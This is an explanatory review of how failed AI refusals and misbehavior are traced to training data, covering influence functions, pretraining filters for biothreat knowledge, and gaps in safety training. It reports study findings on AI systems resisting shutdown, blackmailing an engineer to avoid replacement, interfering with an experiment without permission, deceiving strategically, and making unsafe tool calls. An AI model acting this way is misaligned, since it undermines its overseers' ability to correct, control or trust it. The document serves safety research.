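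Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes. The model may have learned the same content from many paraphrases and might have written the same sentence without the matching document. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence, because a model can express what it learned in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) demonstrates this with code whose variables and functions have been renamed. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it fell behind by about 30 to 45 points on a 100-point measure of how near the top of the list the true source appears. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

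### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions avoid the problem of paraphrase because they compare documents by their effect on the model's parameters, whatever the wording. The technique comes from statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

The aim is to predict how the model would change if its training data included one more copy of a document z. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let f(θ) be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that the model gives a particular dangerous answer. Then

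influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

L(z, θ) is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts z. Its gradient, ∇L(z, θ), lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. Training reduces the loss, so an extra copy of z pushes the parameters against the gradient, which is why there is a minus sign.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss over the training data curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the push in directions where a move would worsen the model's predictions on other documents, and leaves it large where those documents hardly constrain the parameters. The gradient ∇f(θ) lists how fast f changes with each parameter. The raised T means that this list is multiplied entry by entry with the list of parameter shifts and the products are added up, which gives the change in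 f.

The formula follows because a fully trained model is at a minimum of its average loss, where the gradient is zero. Giving z a small extra weight ε adds ε∇L(z, θ) to the gradient, and the parameters must move by approximately −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ) to bring it back to zero. Adding one copy of z to N documents corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing a copy corresponds to ε = −1/N.

Suppose a hypothetical model has one parameter, the gradient of the loss on z is −2, the curvature H is 4 and the gradient of f is 3. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so with 1,000 training documents, another copy of z would raise the log-probability of the answer by about 0.0015. If the other documents constrained the parameter more tightly, with a curvature of 40, the influence would fall to 0.15.

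Nobody can compute this exactly for a large language model. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have more than 10²¹ entries. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, so H may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with a related matrix that always has an inverse. The method then estimates how a model would respond to z if it had to stay close to its present state, which may differ from the result of retraining.

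They made the matrix manageable with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent. They also considered only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens for most of their results. They expect the method to miss abrupt changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. To check accuracy, they compared the estimates with the response of a model kept near its trained state, because retraining for each document would have taken too much computation.

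Despite these limits, the results suggest that answers rarely depend on a handful of documents. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, an influence of 1 means that one more copy of a training sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. They plotted influence scores for eight answers, and scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the answer.

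Larger models were also influenced by documents that were less similar in wording. In one test, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences merely shared phrases with this reply, and one was about Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal tells the crew that it enjoys working with them and is sorry they can't stay.

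Grosse and colleagues computed influence on pretrained models. They explain that the method shows which documents helped make a response part of the model's repertoire before fine-tuning, but not why the finished assistant chose that response over another. For a red-team finding, the method can help explain the capability but not the failed refusal. Explaining that failure calls for attribution within the post-training data.

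### Why the most influential document may not state the fact

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared influence with text search. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and developed an influence method, TrackStar, that could score all 365 million passages in that text. For about 5,400 facts, such as the country where a college is located, they retrieved the ten passages that each method ranked highest.

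They then measured how often at least one of the ten passages stated the fact. To test influence, they trained the finished model for one step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Gecko, the other search method in the table, compares passages by meaning.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
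|---|---|---|
| BM25 text search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko text search | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar influence | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had at least two and a half times the effect on the model. Poor choices by text search don't explain the difference. In a smaller test, training on Wikipedia sentences known to contain each fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

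A passage can make an answer more likely without stating it. One question asked for a Dutch writer's native language, and the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam. Another asked where Alemayehu Shumye had died. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man with the same first name, so the model may have guessed from an association between names and places. Other passages repeated the answer many times in unrelated contexts, which made the model more likely to guess it.

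A passage that does state the fact can also have little measured influence. If the model already predicts it almost perfectly, the loss is close to its minimum and the gradient is near zero, so another copy changes almost nothing. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason they found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts. Their one-step test has the same weakness because it measures how much a finished model can still learn from a passage. A passage from which the model learned the fact early in training might score close to zero, even if the model would never have learned the fact without it.

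An investigator tracing a dangerous fact therefore needs two lists, one of the passages that state the fact and one of the most influential passages. If only the first group is deleted, the model might still be able to guess the fact. Deleting only the second might leave dozens of plain statements of it in the corpus. However, Chang and colleagues found that the two lists grew more alike as models became larger and were trained for longer.

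### Procedures leave fewer traces than facts

Many worrying answers describe how to do something, and these are linked even more weakly to particular documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) computed the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems for each model.

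The answers to the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. The answers to the mathematics problems almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematics problem tended to influence the answers to others of the same type. For problems about the slope of a line, the most influential documents often included a formula or code for calculating slopes, with different numbers. Each document also had less influence on mathematics answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

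Ruis and colleagues checked their method by retraining, which Grosse and colleagues had not done. They removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset, trained the model again and found that its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning data, but they could not repeat the test on pretraining data, which is far larger. The mathematics problems they used were also very easy, and their sample of 2.5 billion tokens was a small part of the pretraining corpus.

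If hazardous procedures work the same way, a model could apply a general method it learned from harmless examples to a dangerous case that no training document describes. A search of the training data for the dangerous case would then find nothing, and an influence analysis would return textbooks and code.

### Retraining without the suspected documents

Retraining a model without certain documents directly tests whether a capability depends on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on the contents of pretraining data as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results, but still lists tracing risky capabilities to particular training examples as a research goal. The strongest test so far is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues compared models pretrained with and without documents on biological threats.

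Their filter began with a blocklist of technical terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on biological threats and related subjects. It flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of mid-training documents. The weak version removed the same pretraining documents, but in mid-training a classifier decided which flagged documents to remove. The classifier had learned from labeled examples to tell threat-related text from general biology, and it removed 4.96 percent of mid-training documents. Running it took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

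All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than once. The harmless proxy questions came from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on which random guessing scores 25 percent. The unfiltered model scored about 50 percent. In a version that hid the answer options and had the models assign a probability to each answer separately, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes a chosen subject.

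The tampering tests helped establish whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge. These models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of threat-related text, while circuit breaking failed far sooner. When O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Knowledge that comes back after unrelated training must still have been in the model, so circuit breaking had only hidden it.

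How much protection this gives is less clear. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already has the training data could reverse the filter for less than $100 in computing costs. O'Brien and colleagues also say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. They expect suitable training text to be harder to obtain, noting that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

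The experiment shows that the removed documents together supplied most of the knowledge the benchmark measures, but it does not identify which of them mattered. A blocklist that removes a twelfth of the corpus must also catch many harmless documents, and removing some of these may have contributed to the result.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and tasks. The models were small by current standards and had no instruction tuning, so nobody could test whether filtering would make them give users worse practical help in conversation. The tests relied on proxy questions, and the unfiltered model got only half of them right, so it is unclear how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

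### When the knowledge comes from the prompt

A model can also give a harmful answer using information it did not learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers about biological threats. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions that an expert could answer from memory but other people would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

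The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They had not learned the facts, but they could read them in the prompt, and no filter aimed at biological threats would remove the ability to read. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstract. No combination of defenses held up when the researchers both fine-tuned a model on threat-related documents and gave it the abstract.

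An investigator should check the transcript before searching the training corpus. If an agent found the key details through a web search, removing them from pretraining would not have prevented the answer. The investigator can run the request again without the search tool or any supplied documents. A much worse answer would show that the model had relied on them, while an equally good one would suggest that the knowledge came from training.

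### Other filtering experiments

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether a filter could be more precise by removing individual tokens, so that a developer could keep a mostly harmless article and delete only the few sentences of concern. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge to preserve.

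Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, but it reduced biology ability less. The largest models with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. It would need about 1/7,000 of the computation used for the largest model with token filtering, and about 1/30 of that used for the largest model with document filtering. Both gaps were wider for larger models.

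In the same experiment, restoring medical ability in the largest models took only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after RMU, a method for erasing knowledge after pretraining. After token removal, it took 13 times as many as after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, had found document filtering more than ten times as resistant to tampering as their post-training defenses. The studies differ in subject, filter, model size and the defense used for comparison, so the advantage of document filtering probably varies a good deal.

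Rathi and Radford also cite a 2025 study from Anthropic by Chen and colleagues, which used classifiers to remove documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They treat it, like *Deep Ignorance*, as evidence that filtering documents can suppress this kind of knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. In the largest model, removing viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 and left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

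The average hid large differences between viruses. Most of the drop came from the family that includes HIV, while prediction performance for the influenza family barely changed, falling by 0.018. A developer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the filter had worked for every virus.

Both studies found that filtering has a larger effect in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues cite a third that found the same in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. The two studies disagree about tampering. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount.

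Bengio and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors, which fits the hypothesis that filtering is suited to knowledge but not to propensities. Filtering errors and damage to dataset quality remain practical obstacles.

### When no particular documents hold the skill

Tracing can fail when many documents teach the same thing. If two manuals both explain how a pump controller handles a sensor fault, a model trained without one can still learn it from the other. Retraining without each manual in turn would suggest that neither had an effect, even though removing both would eliminate the knowledge. Removing whole groups of documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, solves this problem, but only if the developer can tell which documents belong to the group.

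Tracing is harder when the skill combines things that are harmless separately. The sabotage instructions in the pump example might draw on an engineering textbook, a maintenance forum, some controller code and a general understanding of pressure, none of which mentions sabotage. A text search would return scattered phrases, and an influence analysis would return a long list of small contributions. Retraining without any of these sources would remove the skill, but it would also leave the model of little use to an engineer.

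Small amounts of text can also contribute to a capability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents, even though its developers had meant to train it on English. They also acknowledge that documents can improve a capability without containing the knowledge that a filter looks for. Even a perfectly accurate classifier for dangerous content will miss these documents.

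The protein experiment gives a rough idea of how much a model can learn from related material. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 on the correlation scale. Models trained without viral proteins improved by 0.071, or 36 percent as much, though the uncertainty is wide (13 to 60 percent). Some of that smaller improvement probably came from non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, which this version of the filter had left in.

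Dangerous and legitimate knowledge can also be hard to separate within one subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that they share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, so keyword filters cannot tell them apart. It proposes keeping the hazardous sentences in the training data and putting a special marker in front of them, so that the model can learn to refuse questions about them. The paper reports that refusals become more precise when a model retains more of the hazardous subject. In medicine, by contrast, Rathi and Radford found that after the same refusal training, models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of other requests. They think the task was easy because the models only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. Separating dangerous biology from ordinary biology would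 be harder, and their filtered models struggled to distinguish between two branches of medicine.

These experiments don't yet show how often the most capable models assemble dangerous skills from harmless sources. Filtering has a greater effect on larger models, which suggests that they depend heavily on direct sources for specialist knowledge. But Grosse and colleagues found that larger models draw on more abstract similarities, which should make them better at filling gaps. The filtering trends come from models of at most 5 billion parameters, and mostly from tests of text prediction and factual knowledge. A developer could learn more by testing filtered models on complete tasks and scoring knowledge of the facts separately from the ability to combine them. If a filtered model failed on the facts but could complete the task once it was given them, the removed documents had supplied the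 facts, and the ability to combine them had come from elsewhere in training.

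## Refusals that fail because safety training never covered the case

A refusal can fail because the training data lacks examples of how to respond. If developers never showed a model how to respond to a harmful system prompt, no document in the data will explain why it obeys one. Text search, influence scores and retraining without chosen documents are poorly suited to finding this kind of gap, because they all start from something the data contains.

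No developer can write a refusal for every harmful request, so safety training uses a sample and relies on the model to generalize from it. The model usually generalizes to new wordings and subjects within the same kind of conversation. It does so less reliably when the language, the format or the source of the instructions changes, which Wei and colleagues described as mismatched generalization. When the safety training doesn't generalize, the model responds with whatever the rest of its training made likely.

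### What the model falls back on

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Teaching Claude Why* that when safety training covers a situation poorly, a Claude model reverts to its "pretraining prior", the behavior that pretraining led it to expect from an AI in that kind of text. In a dramatic office scenario, for example, the model would continue the drama as an AI in a story might.

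In one test, researchers changed the AI's name in a scenario that gave it a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. Safety training seems to have tied good behavior partly to the Claude character. The test is weaker evidence of where the bad behavior came from, since an unfamiliar name may also have made the scenario look more like fiction.

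In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining creates such expectations. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was aligned, meaning in keeping with the developers' intentions. The other, such as avoiding shutdown, was misaligned but useful for many goals.

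| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions matched by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would pick the aligned action 50 percent of the time, and the model trained on ordinary text picked it only slightly more often. Removing text about AI from the training data improved the model's choices, and adding examples of good behavior improved them much more.

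All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with about 150,000 safety conversations in the SFT data. When the system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AIs. The safety conversations mostly covered misuse and toxic content, while the test questions were about risks such as deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the best model got slightly worse in post-training. Their experiment supports the fallback hypothesis, although a small model's choice between two written options may not predict what a frontier model does with real tools.

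### The same request with tools or in another language

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how well refusals carry over from chat to tool use in five open models. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and posed each one both in plain chat and with tools available, such as a tool for changing a student's grade. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, including acting without a required authorization. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

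The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often each model made an unsafe call on requests it had not refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
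| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The third column would contain only zeros if refusals carried over completely, and would about equal the fourth if they did not carry over at all. Llama's refusals seem to carry over about halfway and Qwen's hardly at all, though the differences for Qwen and Command R are small enough to be chance. Even the larger differences may overstate the transfer, because the requests a model refuses in chat are probably the more blatant ones. Command R called a tool on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rates don't show caution.

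When the system prompt included explicit safety reminders instead of neutral text, the rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal fell from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma and from 37 to 11 percent for Llama. So both models could decline in the tool setting, but often didn't without the reminders. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was also weaker when tools were present. Restoring it prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

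Gupta and colleagues' results are consistent with a coverage gap but don't establish one, because the tool versions of the requests named specific tools and so were worded differently from the chat versions, and because the study did not examine what the five models had trained on. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports the same pattern in stronger systems, finding it in every frontier model tested.

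A similar gap appears between languages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, put harmful requests to Llama 3 8B in ten languages. The model answered unsafely 8.6 percent of the time in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, which have plenty of training text, and 20.2 percent of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The grader did not measure how useful the answers were, so the difference in actual harm could be smaller.

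### Why attribution cannot find a missing example

Training data attribution ranks the examples in the training set by their effect on an answer. The ranking can't include missing examples, and it always has a top result, even when a refusal failed because the relevant examples were missing. In the invented pump case, where the tool-use conversations contained no refusals, an influence analysis of the harmful answer would probably return harmless conversations in which the model completed a controller task, along with some engineering manuals from pretraining.

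An investigator might blame the training data that taught the model to use tools and understand controllers, and delete it. Harmful answers might then become rarer, because a model that is worse at those tasks is also worse at sabotage. This would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis, but the model would still not have been trained to refuse such requests.

The same problem arises in Grosse and colleagues' shutdown example. The science fiction scene that ranked highest may well have made the assistant's reply easier for the model to produce. But the ranking could not have included a conversation that was missing from the data, such as one in which an assistant accepts being shut down.

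Behavior caused by data that is present can be much easier to trace than behavior caused by missing data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an early version of Opus 4 that sometimes referred to Jones Foods, an invented poultry company. The name came from an earlier Anthropic experiment, and about 150,000 published transcripts of that experiment had ended up in the pretraining data. An investigator can trace an unusual name like this to its source, but a missing dataset leaves no such clue in the model's answers.

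The influence formula offers a partial way around this, because a developer can also compute the required gradient for a refusal that is not yet in the training set. They could write several hundred candidate refusals, define f as the log-probability of refusing the requests that the model failed to refuse, and use the formula to predict which candidates would raise f the most.

Suppose a model refuses with 5 percent probability, the developer wants to raise that to 95 percent, and the formula predicts that each new example will raise the log-probability by 0.001. The log-probability must rise by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. If every example had the same effect, that would take about 2,900 examples. In practice, the gradient shrinks as the model learns to refuse, so later examples have less effect.

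Data without any refusals in the tool setting may also hardly constrain the parameters that matter there, leaving the curvature small and poorly known. Dividing by that curvature gives large, uncertain predictions. The scores may still help a developer choose which candidates to try first, but the developer has to train on those candidates to find out whether they work.

### Finding a gap by filling it

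Once an investigator has found where refusals stop, they count how many safety examples share the feature that changed there, such as the language or the format, and how many of those show a refusal. If few or none do, the developer adds refusal examples with that feature, repeats the post-training from the same checkpoint and tests the model on requests that the new examples did not include.

Any extra refusals may make a model more cautious everywhere, so a developer who trains one copy on refusals in the missing setting should train another on the same number of extra refusals from a setting that was already well covered. If refusals with tools fix the tool setting and extra chat refusals don't, the missing setting mattered. If both work equally well, the model may have just needed more safety training. The developer should also test both copies on harmless requests in the new setting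 to see whether either has begun to refuse too much.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, and measured whether the models still called a tool for other harmful requests. In three combinations of model and training recipe, unsafe calls fell while harmless calls continued. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer unsafe calls, but its tool use on harmless requests dropped to 80.7 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, but the results suggest that refusal training in chat sometimes carries over to tool use after very few examples. The absence of tool examples therefore does not by itself prove a gap in what safety training covered.

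Adding refusals can fail even when there is a gap in safety training. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve three models' safety across languages by fine-tuning them on about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages, with responses written by OpenAI's o1-mini. The share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0 to 21.6 percent for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7 to 8.3 percent for Qwen3 8B. For Llama 3 8B it rose from 12.5 to 13.9 percent, which was within the noise.

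The quality of the examples seems to have been part of the problem. About a third of o1-mini's responses were careful discussions close to a harmful subject, where a plain refusal would have been clearer. Removing these responses improved the result, and two of the models ended up safer than they had started. All three had also become worse at mathematics, so the training may have disturbed abilities and habits unrelated to language coverage. A developer who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that the models did not lack multilingual refusals.

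### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

Anthropic found a gap in safety training while testing early versions of Claude Opus 4, which obeyed many clearly harmful system prompts. Given a suitable role, they would help buy stolen identities or plan attacks on infrastructure. They almost always complied in tests where the system prompt asked for help selling sham medical products. The system card describes one such prompt as overriding the model's "normal strong aversion to harmful use-cases", so the model had learned to refuse in other settings.

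While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. This gap matched the failure almost exactly. Checking the list of datasets was enough to find it, whereas an influence analysis would have ranked only the datasets used in fine-tuning.

Anthropic restored the dataset during several rounds of changes to training. The final model rarely obeyed harmful system prompts, and its compliance on the sham medical products fell back to the low level of earlier Claude models. But Anthropic does not think the omission was the only cause, and says that fixing the problem took several types of intervention. The card reports only the combined result of the changes, so it does not show how much the dataset contributed. Repeating the early training with the dataset restored and nothing else changed would have shown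 this.

Another plausible cause is the training that teaches a model to follow system prompts. Most system prompts are legitimate, and a model that learns to obey them has to learn separately when not to. Training on the missing dataset would normally have taught it some of those limits, but perhaps not all.

The gap also affected findings that seemed unrelated. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version and found so much strategic deception that it advised against deploying that version at all. Most of its tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic attributes the findings largely to the model's deference to such prompts. It had no results from the same tests on the final model, so it based this explanation on similar scenarios it ran itself.

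### Why Claude models resorted to blackmail

The system card also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer was having an affair. The scenario left it a choice between blackmail and accepting its replacement. Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values. Nobody had asked it to, so this is not strictly a failed refusal, but the same safety training should have prevented the blackmail.

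Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behavior. Training on other skills, such as coding, might have generalized badly. Or safety training might not have covered such situations, so Claude fell back on its pretraining prior. They now think this gap in safety training was largely responsible. The vast majority of the safety training Anthropic used for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, with no agentic tool use.

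Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account, adds a test on a smaller Claude model. The company ran a scaled-down version of its post-training that focused on alignment data. Misaligned behavior fell only slightly and leveled off early. If the safety training had rewarded blackmail, the rate should have risen, so the result counts against the first explanation.

The researchers then added different kinds of data to Claude Sonnet 4's training. They measured the average rate of misaligned behavior in three tests that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

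| Added training data | Size | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the assistant resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar temptations, which the assistant resists and explains why | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The weak result from the first added dataset is surprising because its roughly 10,000 conversations closely resembled the tests and the assistant behaved well in every one. To get responses that explained why the harmful option was wrong, the researchers added instructions about values and ethics to the system prompt while generating them, then removed those instructions before training. The earlier responses had often just ignored the harmful option.

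Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing responses with the preference model that Anthropic used as the reward model in reinforcement learning. This worked even worse than filtering out the misaligned responses. They believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated on what good behavior looks like in such situations. A coverage gap can therefore extend to the grader. If Anthropic had just added agentic scenarios to reinforcement learning and used this model to score them, it might have replaced a coverage gap with a reward gap.

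In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. For example, one user asks whether automated defenses for a power grid should need less human approval. Claude drafted and revised the requests, answered them, and then rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19 percent, barely lower than with no added data.

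Training on the advice data also led to better results on a broader automated assessment that did not resemble the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Training on imitations of a test can therefore fix the misbehavior that a developer measures without fixing misbehavior in other situations.

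Even Opus 4.5, which scores zero on these tests, fails others. In summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues placed it in a fictional AI laboratory whose team was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. It interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce such failures, so the rate does not show how often they would happen in ordinary use.

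### Changing the expectations directly

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) further trains a model on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues used it to change Claude's expectations about AI without changing the safety conversations that followed. They trained a base model on the documents, then gave it a small amount of generic chat training. A comparison model received only the chat training.

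Training on fourteen million tokens of stories about AIs that behaved well was enough to reduce misaligned behavior significantly, although the stories did not imitate the tests. A much larger set, with stories and documents about Claude's constitution, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. These figures cover only the blackmail test and come from experiments on different models, so they can't be compared with the 22 and 3 percent in the earlier experiments. Adding more text kept improving behavior, up to about 350 million tokens.

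Models learned the constitution more easily from documents than from conversations with the same content. The researchers suspect that training on conversations may partly teach a model that the assistant makes up facts about itself. Even after synthetic document finetuning, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. They had evidently learned about Claude as a character without fully adopting that character.

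Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the improvement lasted by training four versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning on tasks aimed at harmlessness. One version had received only generic training, and the others had also been trained on documents about the constitution. All four became better behaved, and those that started out better remained better. The researchers take this as evidence against both rival explanations, since harmful rewards or bad generalization should have made the models worse.

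That evidence is a weak test of the explanation based on other skills. Both this experiment and the scaled-down post-training concentrated on alignment or harmlessness, so neither reproduced the full mix of coding and other tasks that might have generalized badly. A stronger test would repeat the original training with and without those tasks. Kutasov and colleagues describe such comparisons as the simple way to test whether a particular reinforcement learning environment is to blame.

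The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of format used reinforcement learning on ordinary harmful requests. The researchers left each user's message unchanged but added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human was always present in the conversation. Adding these versions to the plain chat tasks made behavior on the temptation tests improve slightly but significantly faster. This suggests that the narrow format of the earlier safety training contributed to the failures. Because the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, the result can't show which of them mattered.

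### Whether a successful fix identifies the cause

Much of the argument for a coverage gap is that adding data fixed the behavior, so the lack of that data must have caused it. This is correct in one sense. Claude would have resorted to blackmail less often if its training had included the advice data, so the lack of that data was a cause. But the stories and the explained refusals also worked, so by the same reasoning the lack of each was a cause too. The argument gives no reason to single out one of them.

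A working fix also doesn't rule out a harmful influence elsewhere in training. If coding rewards had taught Claude to reach its goals by any means available, three million tokens of thoughtful advice might have counteracted that lesson too. In the Jones Foods case, the cause lay in pretraining, but Anthropic largely stopped the behavior with a targeted dataset added at a later stage.

The advice data poses a problem for the simplest version of the gap account, which says that Claude misbehaved because its safety training contained only chat. If that were the cause, more chat should not have fixed the misbehavior. But the advice data was all chat, and it worked as well as a set of imitated tests 28 times its size. Imitated tests without explanations had little effect, even though they covered the tempting situations.

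A better version of the account is that Claude had not learned the reasons behind good behavior well enough to apply them in a new setting. Whether training covers a case depends on which situations the data includes and on how well the lessons generalize, and explanations seem to generalize better than examples alone. This fits the results of the rewriting step, where the advice data did almost nothing until Claude had improved the answers. But this version is harder to test, because a developer can't tell whether a model has learned the reasons by counting training conversations that involve tools.

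The composition of the training data, the effect of adding tool descriptions and the flat result of the scaled-down run all support a gap in safety training as the main explanation for the blackmail, though it is less certain exactly what was missing. Kutasov and colleagues studied mostly small and mid-sized Claude models, and they acknowledge that they can't fully explain why some of the methods work.

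### Science fiction as the culprit

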